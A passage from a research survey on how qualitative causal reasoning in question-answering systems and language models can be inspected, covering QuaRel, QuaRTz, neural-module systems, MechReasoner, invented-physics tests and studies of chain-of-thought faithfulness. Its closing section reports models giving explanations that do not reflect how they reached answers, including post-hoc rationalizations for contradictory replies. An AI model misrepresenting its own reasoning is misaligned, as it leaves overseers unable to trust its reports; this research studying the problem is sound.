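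With both parts, accuracy rose to 85.0% and contradictions fell to 10.3%. However, only part of the improvement came from logic. As a control, Asai and Hajishirzi added ordinary paraphrases instead of reversed questions. On QuaRel's development set, accuracy was 81.1% without extra data, 83.3% with paraphrases, 84.5% with reversed questions, and 85.1% with the penalty as well. Contradictions fell from 19.2% to 14.5% with paraphrases alone. They play down the effect of paraphrasing, which was negligible on another dataset, but on QuaRel it produced about half of each improvement.

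Better consistency helps with one of the four audit checks, because someone who knows the model's answer to a question can more reliably predict its answer to the reversed question. But there is no intermediate step to inspect, and when the model contradicts itself, an inspector can't tell which link or word was responsible.

### Moving the causal link into a network

Mitra, Baral and colleagues (2019), in *A Generate-Validate Approach to Answering Questions about Qualitative Relationships*, also used explicit statements, but wrote them in English. Their program has 46 templates, such as "X has more friction", and replaces X with each noun phrase in the question. For a story about a kitten scratching a carpet and then its own skin, ten noun phrases produce 460 sentences, including "carpet has more friction" but also "trial and error has more friction".

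One network then finds the sentence that best expresses each answer option. A second network scores how well the story supports each of those two sentences, and the program picks the option with more support. This reached 76.6% on QuaRel, about eight points better than QuaSP+. Much of the gain came from general language skill. With an older network in both roles and only QuaRel data, the score was 71.2%. It rose to 76.6% when the researchers used BERT as the second network and also trained it on a large collection of ordinary sentence pairs.

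None of the system's steps applies a causal link, although its sentences look like readable reasoning. In the story about the kitten, carpet is rougher than skin, and the options concern heat. The program leaves it to the second network to connect roughness with heat. Mitra and colleagues used QuaRel's list of links to generate training examples for this network, hoping it would learn them. After training, the links exist only in the network's weights.

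Most of the system's 129 test-set errors arose at this point. In one question, Nell has very thick hair, Lynn's hair is much thinner, and the reader has to say whose hair is stronger. The first network interpreted both options correctly. The second gave "nell has more strength" a score of 0.00003 and "lynn's hair has more strength" a score of 0.01, so the program chose Lynn.

An inspector can tell from these scores which network failed, but not whether it had failed to learn that thicker hair is stronger or had learned this and misread the story. If the reasoner had an explicit link between thickness and strength, the inspector could distinguish the two by checking whether the link or the logical form was wrong. The network is also harder to repair, because changing a link would require generating new training examples (the original set had more than 350,000) and training the network again.

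### Right answers from wrong signs

Narayana (2020), in *Interpretable Question Answering using Deep Embedded Knowledge Reasoning*, built a network that calculates its answer from intermediate signs. For each question, it looks for five direction words: two in the general statement, one in the question, and one for each option. It gives each word a value between −1 (less) and +1 (more), and scores an option $X$ as

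$$\text{score}(X) = (s_1 s_2)\,(s_q s_X)\,m_X$$

The first bracket is the sign of the link in the general statement. The second compares the change in the question with the change in the option, and $m_X$ depends on whether the option is about the right world.

For Mona's city, the statement is "More pollutants mean poorer air quality", so $s_1 = +1$ and $s_2 = -1$. The city produces more pollutants, so $s_q = +1$. Option (A), "increases", gets (−1)(+1) = −1, and option (B), "decreases", gets (−1)(−1) = +1, so the program correctly picks (B).

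The network can also arrive at (B) through mistakes that cancel. If it assigns the wrong signs to both "more" and "poorer", the mistakes cancel in the first bracket. If it reverses the sign in the question and the signs of both options, the mistakes cancel in the second. Of the 32 ways to assign +1 or −1 to the five words, eight give (B), and only one of those eight is correct.

This happened in one experiment, in which Narayana trained the network to find the right words but not to give them the right signs. The network answered 74.1% of QuaRTz test questions correctly, but its signs for the two words in the general statement were right only 16% and 17% of the time, and the other three signs were right 50% of the time. The network had nearly always reversed the signs of both words in the statement, so the reversals would usually have canceled.

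The record is faithful in one sense, because the program multiplied those numbers to get its answer, and deleting or changing one would change the result. But an inspector who read −1 as "less", as the design intends, would misunderstand what the network was doing. When Narayana trained the same network on the signs as well, answer accuracy rose by only four points, to 78.2%, while the accuracy of the signs rose to between 78% and 94%. Training on answers alone had done little to make the network use the signs as labeled, and annotated steps were needed to make them readable.

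The complete system scored 79.8% on QuaRTz and 81.2% on QuaRel. Narayana used the system's record to sort the 87 errors on the QuaRTz development set by cause. In 35 of them, the network found the right word but gave it the wrong sign. For example, one statement says that particles pass on energy more quickly when they are closer together. When a question described particles moving farther apart, the network took "farther" to mean more closeness instead of less.

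The network picked the wrong word in another 28 cases, and six errors came from a shortcut in the program. To simplify the arithmetic, the program treats the world described in the question as the one in option (A). When a question said that an elephant has more blood than a wren and listed the wren first, the program assigned the extra blood to the wren. An inspector can trace this fault to a single assumption and fix it there, while the misreading of "farther" lies in the network's weights.

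### Neural modules

*Prediction or Comparison* (Ren, Huang and Gao, 2021) reported the best scores of the period, 89.9% on QuaRTz and 86.8% on QuaRel. Its system first decides whether a question asks for a prediction about one situation or a comparison between two, then runs a series of small neural modules, each of which does one step.

One QuaRTz statement is that the greater the mass of two objects, the stronger the gravitational pull between them. In the matching prediction question, Mona adds clay to some clay balls, and the reader must say how the pull changes. A comparison question based on the same statement asks about two very heavy planets and two lighter ones. The table shows each module's task and score. For modules that highlight words, the score is F1, which measures overlap with the words people marked, on a scale from 0 to 100.

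| Module | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning type | Choose prediction or comparison | 88.0% |
| Find cause and effect | Highlight "mass" and "gravitational pull" in the statement | F1 of 72.6 and 67.0 |
| Polarity check | Decide whether the two rise together | 88.8% |
| Find world (prediction) | Highlight the situation in the question | F1 of 76.4 |
| Value prediction (prediction) | Decide whether the cause goes up or down | 91.5% |
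| Find worlds (comparison) | Highlight both situations | F1 of 77.3 and 74.9 |
| World comparison (comparison) | Decide which situation has more of the cause | 84.6% |

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. About 85% of the training questions are predictions, so a module that always chose "prediction" would be nearly as accurate as the reasoning-type module. (The paper's text gives the reasoning-type module's accuracy as 90.1%, not 88.0%.) In QuaRTz, 72% of the links are positive, so the right baseline for the polarity check is 72%, not 50%. The F1 scores, however, may be too low, because it is often unclear where a phrase begins and ends. If any overlap counts as a success, they rise to between 78 and 83.

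A fixed table then combines the results. If gravitational pull increases with mass and the mass goes up, the program writes a sentence saying that the larger mass will cause more gravitational pull. A final network takes this sentence instead of the original statement, along with the question and the options, and chooses an answer.

Nothing in the design ensures that the modules determine that answer, because the final network also reads the question. BERT could answer 68.8% of QuaRTz questions correctly without any statement, so the final network, which is based on the stronger RoBERTa, could presumably answer many of them regardless of the generated sentence.

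The accuracy of the modules also suggests that some right answers don't come from the sentence. In a prediction question, "more" or "less" in the sentence is correct if the polarity check and the value prediction are both right, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel. If the two modules make their errors independently, the probability of this is

$$0.888 \times 0.915 + 0.112 \times 0.085 \approx 82\%$$

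Yet the system answered 89.9% of all questions correctly. This isn't conclusive, because the modules may tend to fail on the same questions, and more of their errors would then cancel out.

Ren and colleagues examined 60 errors and traced 48 to the modules. This helps locate faults and suggests that a wrong sentence from a module can lead the final network to a wrong answer. But because the sample contains only wrong answers, it can't show how often the network reached the right answer despite a wrong sentence. An inspector would need to know that before trusting the modules' output as an explanation. A direct test would be to change "more" to "less" in the generated sentence and see how often the answer switches.

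The steps within the chain are open to similar doubt. The polarity check is supposed to judge the link between the two highlighted quantities. In one experiment, the researchers trained this module without training the one that highlights the quantities. The highlights were almost entirely wrong, with F1 scores of 8.3 and 9.6, but the polarity check was still right 83.3% of the time. This is possible because RoBERTa represents each word in a way that reflects the whole sentence, so even the wrong words carry information about the link. Correct highlights raised accuracy to 88.8%. But when the system highlights "mass" and "gravitational pull" and reports a positive link, an inspector can't assume that it got the link from those words.

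### Scores in 2025 and 2026

QuaRTz is still in use. AlGhamdi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on it in 2024, and Lian and Forbus worked with it in 2025. More recent answer scores come from *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), which collected answers from six openly available models that write out long reasoning before answering. It included up to 1,000 QuaRTz questions per model.

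| Model | Right answers on QuaRTz |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | 79% |
| Magistral-Small | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 94% |

The best of these roughly match the human average of 95.0%. None of the six has more than 33 billion parameters, and far more capable models now exist, so 94% is probably a lower bound on what current systems can score. With scores this high, answer accuracy on QuaRTz no longer distinguishes good systems from each other very well.

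Khanmohammadi and colleagues also split each model's written reasoning into segments and had another language model, GPT-5-nano, grade them. For QwQ-32B, 50% of the segments on QuaRTz were correct, 22% were incorrect, and 28% had no result to grade. For EXAONE-Deep-32B, the figures were 46%, 17% and 37%. Roughly 30% of the gradable segments were therefore wrong, compared with only 6% of the final answers. Models like these often try out an answer and then correct themselves, which could explain much of the difference.

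These grades are a much looser check than QuaRel's logical forms. They measure whether a segment arrives at something correct, not whether the model identified the right quantities, gave the link the right sign, or kept the two situations apart. A segment with a faulty step could therefore get a good grade, just as QuaSP+ could choose the right answer with an inexact logical form.

The project tested whether another program could tell from a model's reasoning when its answer was wrong. The researchers trained such programs on QuaRTz and nine other datasets and tested them on six new ones. The best score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That would be a weak basis for deciding which answers a person should check.

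Recent models can still change their answers when the wording changes. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about relations such as north and south, or in front and behind, and asked each question again in an equivalent form. Qwen3.5-27B answered 82.9% of the original questions and 77.1% of the equivalent ones correctly, and its two answers agreed in 74.5% of pairs. These questions are not causal, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 19.2% contradiction rate that Asai and Hajishirzi found in RoBERTa.

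Part of the inconsistency may also come from the test's limit of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. Gemma-4-31B often started to write out its reasoning and ran out of space before answering. Its two answers agreed in 72.9% of pairs when a missing answer counts as a disagreement, and in 91.6% of pairs where both answers were readable. The paper concludes that Gemma's accuracy scores on the task measure whether it keeps to the answer format. An auditor who saw only those scores would have mistaken formatting failures for reasoning errors.

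### Exposure to the datasets

The risk that a model has already seen the questions is especially high for these recent scores, as the first section's warning applies directly to how the questions were chosen. Khanmohammadi and colleagues took their QuaRTz questions from the public training split, which is meant for training models. A developer could have included it on purpose, or a model could have learned from it by accident as part of a large collection of web pages. The scores also aren't strictly comparable with the 89.9% of Ren and colleagues, who used the 784 questions in the test split.

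The early results are easier to interpret. BERT came out in 2018 and QuaRTz in 2019, so BERT's original training data can't have included the questions. Its score of 68.8% without the general statements must have come from broader knowledge and whatever it learned from the QuaRTz training questions. QuaRTz keeps all questions based on the same statement in the same split. It also reports that scores stayed about the same on splits with no overlap in topic between training and testing. None of these precautions protects against a model whose original training data included the whole dataset.

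A model might answer the question about Mona's city using a fact it has read many times, that pollution makes air worse, and this is a legitimate use of knowledge about the world. But it might instead have read that the answer to this particular question is (B), in which case its score on the question doesn't show how it would handle a new one. High accuracy could come from either kind of memory or a mixture of both.

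The flipped questions guard well against word matching but do little against memorization, because the flipped versions and their answers are public too. The annotations are public as well. QuaRel's logical forms have been available since 2018, so a language model that translates Alan's story into the correct form may be reproducing text from its training data. This weakens one of the main advantages of these datasets, because a correct intermediate step is no longer clear evidence that the system can work out that step itself.

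Mistakes in the answer key offer one possible check for memorization. Narayana found five among the 87 questions that his system got wrong in the QuaRTz development set. In one, Joe's car has more mass than Flo's, and the general statement is that objects with more mass contain more matter. The answer is clearly Joe's car, but the key lists Flo's. A model that reasons correctly should differ from the key on such questions, so one that reliably matches it has probably memorized the answers. Five questions could reveal memorization but are too few to measure its extent.

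Prior exposure to a benchmark can affect an explicit system's parser but not its reasoner. The reasoner that applies q-(friction, distance) to Alan's car stores nothing from earlier questions, so it would derive the same answer from the same logical form even if the dataset had never been published. But if the parser is a language model, it may have been trained on both the question and its logical form. This can inflate the hybrid system's score on QuaRel or QuaRTz, just as it can inflate a language model's, even though every step after the parser is sound.

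## Tests that change the rules or supply the mechanism

A language model trained on the QuaRTz answers can answer from memory that pollution worsens Mona's air. Memory helps much less when a researcher changes the rules so that the usual answer is wrong, or writes a mechanism into the prompt and asks what follows from it. Both kinds of test bear on the common claim that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

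### What pattern matching predicts

A strong form of the claim, which Højer (2025) sets out in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, is that reasoning-like output comes from statistical regularities in how a model predicts text and not from logical rules, so nothing guarantees that the output will be consistent. The claim is hard to test directly because a rich enough set of regularities could give the right answer to almost any question.

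Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, propose a way to test whether a system applies an abstract rule or responds to the whole scene. Replacing one object with another in the same role shouldn't change the answer if the system applies a rule, but it might if the system responds to the whole scene. In one scenario, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, but people and models both tended to get this wrong. When coffee replaced the soup, 79% of people correctly chose "colder", compared with fewer than 1% when stew replaced it.

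A qualitative causal model would treat coffee and stew identically, since heat has no path from the stove to either of them. (The parser would still have to notice the table.)

Across the whole test, 142 people averaged 71%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday human reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching, so mistakes of this kind can't show that models lack something people have. That is a fair objection to the usual contrast between people and models, but an auditor still needs to be able to predict answers. If a person's or a model's answer depends on whether the bowl contains coffee or stew, nobody can predict it from a rule about heat.

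### Familiar problems with altered details

One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days, and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday. They made 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models and 100 people. The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people solved 50.5% and 80.5%. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating a plain question as a riddle.

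To measure memorization, the researchers showed each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that models can recall a familiar answer instead of reading the question. However, none of the models used extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct, literal answer to most of the altered riddles.

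A model that states a new rule doesn't always follow it. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) tested three small models on arithmetic in which addition comes before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. Versions that had learned from feedback on final answers lost between 24 and 36 percentage points of accuracy. They often wrote down the new rule correctly and then calculated by the old one, so an inspector who read only the stated rule would mispredict the model's answer.

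Longer chains of reasoning seem to make this worse. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) asked models the same questions about original and altered databases. Models often read a single altered value correctly, but they were more likely to rely on what they had learned in training as questions required more steps. Stronger models did better, but the gap remained.

Simple lookup is only part of the explanation, though. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on effects reported in published policy studies, and a study's citation count did not predict whether models got its finding right. Models were right only 39% of the time on a famous experiment in which daycare centers fined parents for late pickups and more parents came late. A model reciting the literature should have done well here, while one assuming that fines discourage lateness, as they usually would, would get the direction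 of the effect wrong.

Results like these also become outdated quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that specific failures in applying supplied rules with exceptions, documented in March 2026, had largely disappeared in newer models within months. On 20 harder cases, GPT-5.4 got 19 right at its default setting, where it answered immediately, and got the remaining one right when set to reason briefly first.

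### A mechanism in the prompt

*MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) presents the test closest to the symbolic methods described earlier. Each prompt contains a full qualitative description of a mechanism, such as an electrical circuit, a spring and damper, or several masses exchanging heat. A simulator computes exactly what the description allows, and its output serves as the answer key.

The laws in these descriptions are confluences, which are sums of signs that have to balance. Alan's two ramps aren't in the benchmark, but they show how a confluence works. The distance the car rolls is its starting height divided by the floor's resistance, so the differences between the two runs must satisfy

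$$DQ(\text{height}) - DQ(\text{friction}) - DQ(\text{distance}) = 0$$

Only the sign of each term is known, so the sum can balance only if all the terms are zero or if at least one is positive and another is negative. If the height is the same and the carpet has more friction, the first term is zero and the second is negative. The third then has to be positive, so the distance is lower on the carpet. If the carpet's ramp is also steeper, the first term is positive and the second is negative, so the sum can balance whatever the distance is.

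An admissible interpretation is a complete set of qualitative values that satisfies every law. With equal ramps there is only one. With a steeper ramp there are three, in which the car rolls further, the same distance, or less far, and the simulator keeps them all. A claim about a state is plausible if at least one interpretation supports it, and necessary if all of them do. "The car rolls less far on the carpet" is necessary with equal ramps but only plausible with a steeper one. QuaRel's logical forms can't express the difference between plausible and necessary claims.

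The simulator builds an episode graph to represent change over time. Each node combines the states of the components (moving forward or at rest, for example) with one admissible interpretation, and each edge is a change that could happen next. Every change needs a cause, and continuous quantities can't skip values, so a car rolling forward has to stop before it can roll backward. These graphs can be large, and Gusicuma and Freitas illustrate one with 3,888 reachable edges for a coupled electrical and thermal mechanism.

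The benchmark has 1,120 items over 18 mechanisms, in six families of tasks. Nine models took it, and the table gives the three best.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items | GPT-5.5 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State consistency | Find which combinations of component states the laws allow | 212 | 79.7% | 25.9% | 7.1% |
| Episode-graph transitions | List every component change that could occur within a few steps | 100 | 78.0% | 57.0% | 45.0% |
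| Trace faithfulness | Count the unsupported steps in a set of derivations | 224 | 75.4% | 43.3% | 2.2% |
| Functional recovery | Judge whether each repair plan is unsafe, too late or successful | 288 | 62.5% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Plausibility | Decide whether some path through the graph fits each story | 136 | 36.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Necessity | Decide whether a claim holds on every relevant edge | 160 | 23.1% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
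| All | | 1,120 | 60.9% | 32.2% | 16.9% |

One mistake makes a whole item wrong, so a model's score can be much lower than its accuracy on individual judgments. A plausibility item has 32 stories. GPT-5.5 judged 89.2% of the stories correctly but got all 32 right in only 36.0% of items. On state consistency, it made 98.4% of the individual judgments correctly but scored 79.7%.

GPT-5.5 did poorly on necessity even without strict scoring, judging only 65.6% of individual claims correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Each item normally has four claims, two of them necessary, so someone who knew this and picked two at random would get about 17% of items fully right. The prompt lists all the edges, so the task involves little physics. The model has to search the edges for a single counterexample, which is trivial for a program but apparently difficult for GPT-5.5.

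### Finding unsupported steps

Trace faithfulness is the task most like an audit. Each step in a derivation lists a quantity, a law, and the values the quantity could have before and after the step. The step is faithful if the earlier values are up to date and the law produces exactly the later ones.

With equal ramps, for example, a step would be faithful if it started with all three possibilities for the distance, cited the confluence above, and concluded "less far". Concluding "less far or the same" would be unfaithful, because the law rules out "the same". Citing an unrelated law to reach "less far" would also be unfaithful, even though the conclusion is true. After a bad step, the model has to continue from the values shown, so that the same mistake isn't counted again.

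Each item contains 132 to 264 steps, and the model reports how many are unfaithful. GPT-5.5 gave the exact number 75.4% of the time, compared with 4.5% for always giving the most common number. If its mistakes were independent and never canceled out, it would make about one mistake per 700 steps. The real rate could be higher, because missing one unfaithful step and wrongly counting a faithful one leaves the total unchanged. The total also doesn't show which steps the model rejected, so an auditor using GPT-5.5 as a checker would want it to list them.

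### Harder mechanisms and the limits of the test

Gusicuma and Freitas sorted the items in each task into four groups by how much a model has to consider, such as the number of steps or edges. GPT-5.5 scored 76.1% on the simplest group and 38.0% on the hardest. Scores fell with complexity for all nine models, and the pattern remained after a statistical adjustment for prompt and answer length.

Accuracy would decline somewhat even if each judgment stayed equally easy. A model that made one mistake per 700 steps would get about 83% of the 132-step trace items right but only 69% of the 264-step items. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by about 20 points or more in every task, so accumulated mistakes probably explain some of the drop but not all.

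A symbolic program that read the same prompts solved all 1,120 items. This doesn't settle the dispute about coverage, because the prompts follow fixed templates and the program didn't have to parse the ordinary English that defeated QuaRel's hand-written parser. The program also shares its rules with the simulator that made the answer key, so its perfect score shows that the prompts contain enough information, not that the key is right. A separate check of the simulator against numerical simulations found no contradictions in 341 situations.

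The models worked without tools, and GPT-5.5 ran at low reasoning effort. A model that could run code might write its own solver. Stronger models have also appeared since GPT-5.5, so 60.9% should not be taken as an upper limit. The laws are those of ordinary physics, so knowing how springs behave could help with some items, but it would hardly be enough to produce an exact list of possible transitions.

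### Invented physical worlds

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, removed that help by changing the laws of physics without telling the models the new ones. Each model read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to find rules that explained them. In a fresh session, it rewrote its rules so that someone else could apply them. It then used the rewritten rules to predict what would happen in new situations, and reviewed its work for errors. Only the written output passed from one session to the next.

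In the simplest of the three worlds, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster. In "Decay World", every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a cup and the radius of an orbit. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts per world.

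| World | Attempts passed | Numerical predictions in the wrong direction | Right direction, wrong ratio | Failed attempts in which the review found no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 6 of 15 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 5 of 6 |
| Aristotle | 6 of 15 | Mostly qualitative | Mostly qualitative | 7 of 9 |
| Decay World | 0 of 15 | 0 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 10 of 15 |

(The last column leaves out three F = mv attempts that failed only because the rules were badly organized.)

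The wrong ratios in Decay World usually came from applying ordinary physics. One observation describes a spring whose swing shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, which matches a loss of 1% per second, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. In ordinary physics, a spring's energy depends on the square of its swing. A model that applied the 1% loss to the energy instead would correctly predict a smaller swing, but would calculate about 6 cm. Zhang found that models typically made this kind of mistake after stating the decay rule correctly, much like the small models that wrote down the new order of arithmetic and then didn't follow it.

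The perfect record on direction is less impressive than it looks because everything in Decay World shrinks, so "down" is nearly always right. Cups cool and spinning tops slow down in the real world too, so a model using only everyday associations could get most of these directions right. A better test would include quantities that change in the opposite direction from what they do in the real world.

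As with QuaRel's parsers, predictions could also be right when the rules behind them were wrong. In 25 of the 45 attempts, a model's rules failed at one of the two rule-writing stages, yet in nine of those 25 all its predictions passed. Some failures were minor or concerned wording, since Zhang banned terms from modern physics. Claude lost credit in one attempt partly for writing "I will not silently import a standard-physics answer", which revealed knowledge of that answer. But in the F = mv world, Gemini reverted to ordinary mechanics in four of its five attempts and still passed the prediction stage in three of them.

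The scores depend on judgment. Two language models graded every stage, and a person settled their disagreements. In Decay World, one grader reported banned words that weren't in the text or weren't on the list. The person could catch such errors only when the other grader disagreed. Five attempts per model are also too few to rank the three models.

### Two meanings of "qualitative"

GPT-5.5 took both tests. In the invented worlds, none of the models got a direction wrong, and their errors were numerical. GPT-5.5 failed about 39% of MechReasoner's items, even though they require no calculation.

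Each prediction in Zhang's study is about whether one quantity goes up or down, as are most QuaRel and QuaRTz questions. MechReasoner questions are about what is possible or what must happen in every case, so a model has to keep track of many alternatives. A model that picked one direction would fail a question like the one about Alan's two ramps. MechReasoner prompts are also long, with up to 73,866 tokens, and one mistake makes the whole item wrong. On individual judgments about which states the laws allow, GPT-5.5 was almost as accurate as the models in Zhang's study were on direction.

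*Physically Viable World Models* (2026) found a similar split when it gave a model pictures of a ball rolling down a ramp and changed one property at a time. The model usually predicted correctly that more friction would reduce sliding, or that a lower release would reduce the impact. It did less well on thresholds, which determine whether an effect happens at all. So models may be reliable on questions like the one about Alan's car but unreliable when several influences compete or when the size of an effect matters.

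The two studies also had different results on error-finding. GPT-5.5 counted unsupported steps in MechReasoner's derivations with high accuracy, but when its own rules or predictions in the invented worlds contained an error, it reported no errors in four of six attempts. One possible reason is that each MechReasoner step is labeled with the law it uses and can be checked against an exact standard, while Zhang's models had to review several pages of their own prose. If so, an explicit record would help a language model check a derivation for the same reason it helps a person.

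### Mechanical problems with pictures

In *Evaluation of Small Vision-Language Models on Qualitative Mechanical Problems*, a paper for a 2025 workshop, Ansah, Banerjee and Ghimire (2026) graded the reasoning that models wrote before each answer, which neither of the previous two studies did. They tested Gemma-3, with 4 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion, both very small by current standards. The test set was 30 practice problems for the Bennett test, the employment test from which Klenk and colleagues took problems for their analogy program.

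| | Gemma-3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 9 | 12 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer, flawed reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong answer, missed or misread the picture | 7 | 6 |

Gemma's 11 right answers (37%) are not far above chance, since the problems offer three to five options. Of the two models' 25 right answers, four came with flawed reasoning. In one problem, three turbines turn in a river while a jet of water falls on each. Turbine C runs fastest because its jet pushes the same way as the river. Qwen chose C, but its explanation was that the jet has longer to speed up before it hits C's blades. If someone moved the pipes, a reader relying on this explanation would predict the wrong turbine.

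Another problem asks whether a submarine will hear a blast sooner through air or through water. Qwen wrote that sound travels faster in water, which was enough to answer the question because the two distances in the picture were the same. But it then decided that distance mattered more and that the submarine in the air scenario was closer. In causal model terms, Qwen had the right link but a false fact about the scene, so its written steps at least suggest where to look for the fault. With 30 problems and two models, the study can show that these mismatches occur but not how common they are in general.

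### From a good score to an inspectable process

Tests that alter or supply the rules provide evidence that ordinary accuracy scores can't. Suppose a prompt describes a world in which friction makes things roll further, and a model reverses its answer about Alan's car. If its answers keep changing to match the stated rules, they depend on those rules and not just on remembered facts about cars and carpets. GPT-5.5's results on transitions and traces are hard to explain by recall, because the exact answers depend on long descriptions that the simulator generated. In that limited sense, the model is drawing inferences. Calling this pattern matching explains little unless someone specifies which patterns the model uses and what errors they would produce.

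But this dependence is between inputs and outputs, and many different processes could produce it. Gusicuma and Freitas note that success on their benchmark would not establish that a model computes with the mechanism internally. Even if a language model matched their symbolic program's perfect score, an inspector would have its answers and any written reasoning, but no record like the program's of which law ruled out which state.

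## Whether a language model's written reasoning explains its answer

Most current language models will write a few sentences about friction along with their answer about Alan's car. If those sentences produced the answer, an inspector could check them much like the lines of a derivation. Researchers have tested whether such explanations produce the answers by reading them to see whether they support the answers. They have also changed the question, the reasoning or the prompt to see how the answer changes.

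### Explanations of QuaRTz answers

The study closest to this subject is by AlGhamdi and colleagues, which also supplied the submarine example. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 2,694 QuaRTz questions and asked for an answer letter and a justification. GPT-3.5 answered 73.8% correctly and GPT-4 83.3%. The researchers then read explanations and sorted the faulty ones by hand into four kinds. They also repeated the experiment with QuaRTz's annotations of causes, effects and directions in the prompt.

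| Fault in the explanation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, annotated | GPT-4 | GPT-4, annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details | 27 | 87 | 30 | 95 |
| Misunderstood scientific concept | 15 | 34 | 1 | 79 |
| Right principle, wrong conclusion | 43 | 71 | 26 | 65 |
| Wrong causal relationship | 24 | 21 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 109 | 213 | 59 | 244 |

A wrong causal relationship in written reasoning corresponds to a wrong sign in a causal model. In one incorrect explanation, doubling greenhouse gases in the atmosphere blocks heat from reaching the surface and so cools the planet.

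The submarine answer belongs in the third row, because the model stated the link between depth and pressure correctly and then chose the wrong depth. For this question, QuaRTz's annotations label "easier" as the low end of the effect and "500 feet" as the low end of the cause. A program with a positive link between depth and pressure would match "easier" to "500 feet". If the program got the answer wrong, an inspector could look up what it had recorded for "easier", but the model's paragraph contains no such record.

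Another example may be a case of swapped worlds. The question was whether a rock half a mile underground has a lower or higher temperature than a rock a mile down. The model correctly explained that the deeper rock is hotter but answered "higher", perhaps because it was answering about the deeper rock.

AlGhamdi and colleagues set out to study faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. But reading an explanation can show only whether it is true and supports the chosen answer, so the study measures consistency more than faithfulness. The two can differ, as in a question about what happens to total resistance when a series circuit loses resistors. The model worked out that resistance should decrease, but added that the annotations seemed to point to an increase. The researchers used this explanation as an example of irrelevant details, but it may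 be one of the most faithful in the study if the annotations did sway the model.

With the annotations, GPT-4 got only seven more questions right, but the number of faulty explanations rose from 59 to 244. These counts can't be converted into rates because it is unclear from the paper how many explanations the researchers read. The researchers also warn that their hand sorting may be subjective.

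GPT-3.5 gave no explanation for 911 questions, and GPT-4 gave no answer to 169. If the accuracy figure counts those 169 as wrong, GPT-4 was right on about 89% of the questions it answered.

A language model produces text from left to right, so an explanation written after the answer letter can't have helped to produce it. The main prompt asked the models to choose and then justify. A second prompt asked for the justification first, but both prompts listed the answer field before the explanation field, so the models may have written the letter first with both.

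### The same comparison in both directions

A stronger test is to ask a question and its reverse. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether one film came out later than another, and then swapped the two films. Exactly one of the two answers should be Yes. They built 4,834 pairs and collected ten responses to each question from 15 models, with no hints or tricks in the prompts.

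In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash first had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered No. The second question swapped the two places, so the same reasoning should have led to Yes. Instead, the model wrote that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, and answered No again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered No to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

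A model could also contradict itself by guessing, so the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three criteria:

1. The model is right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on its reverse.
2. Its answers to all the questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 points from an even split.
3. On the question it does worse on, the lean favors the wrong answer.

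| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rate, two pairs out of 4,834, came from a version of Claude with a limit of 1,024 tokens for thinking. It declined to answer at least once on 27% of the questions, so it had fewer chances to contradict itself. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it declined far less often, sometimes made up reasons for a Yes or No, and had a slightly higher rate of unfaithful pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues also estimate that about 2% of the dataset is still ambiguous, which is higher than the rate of unfaithful pairs for any of the last five models in the table.

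The test detects only one fault, an unstated lean towards Yes or No, so the low rates don't mean that nearly all of these models' explanations are faithful. A model that answers both questions correctly could still have reached its answers in a different way from the one it wrote down.

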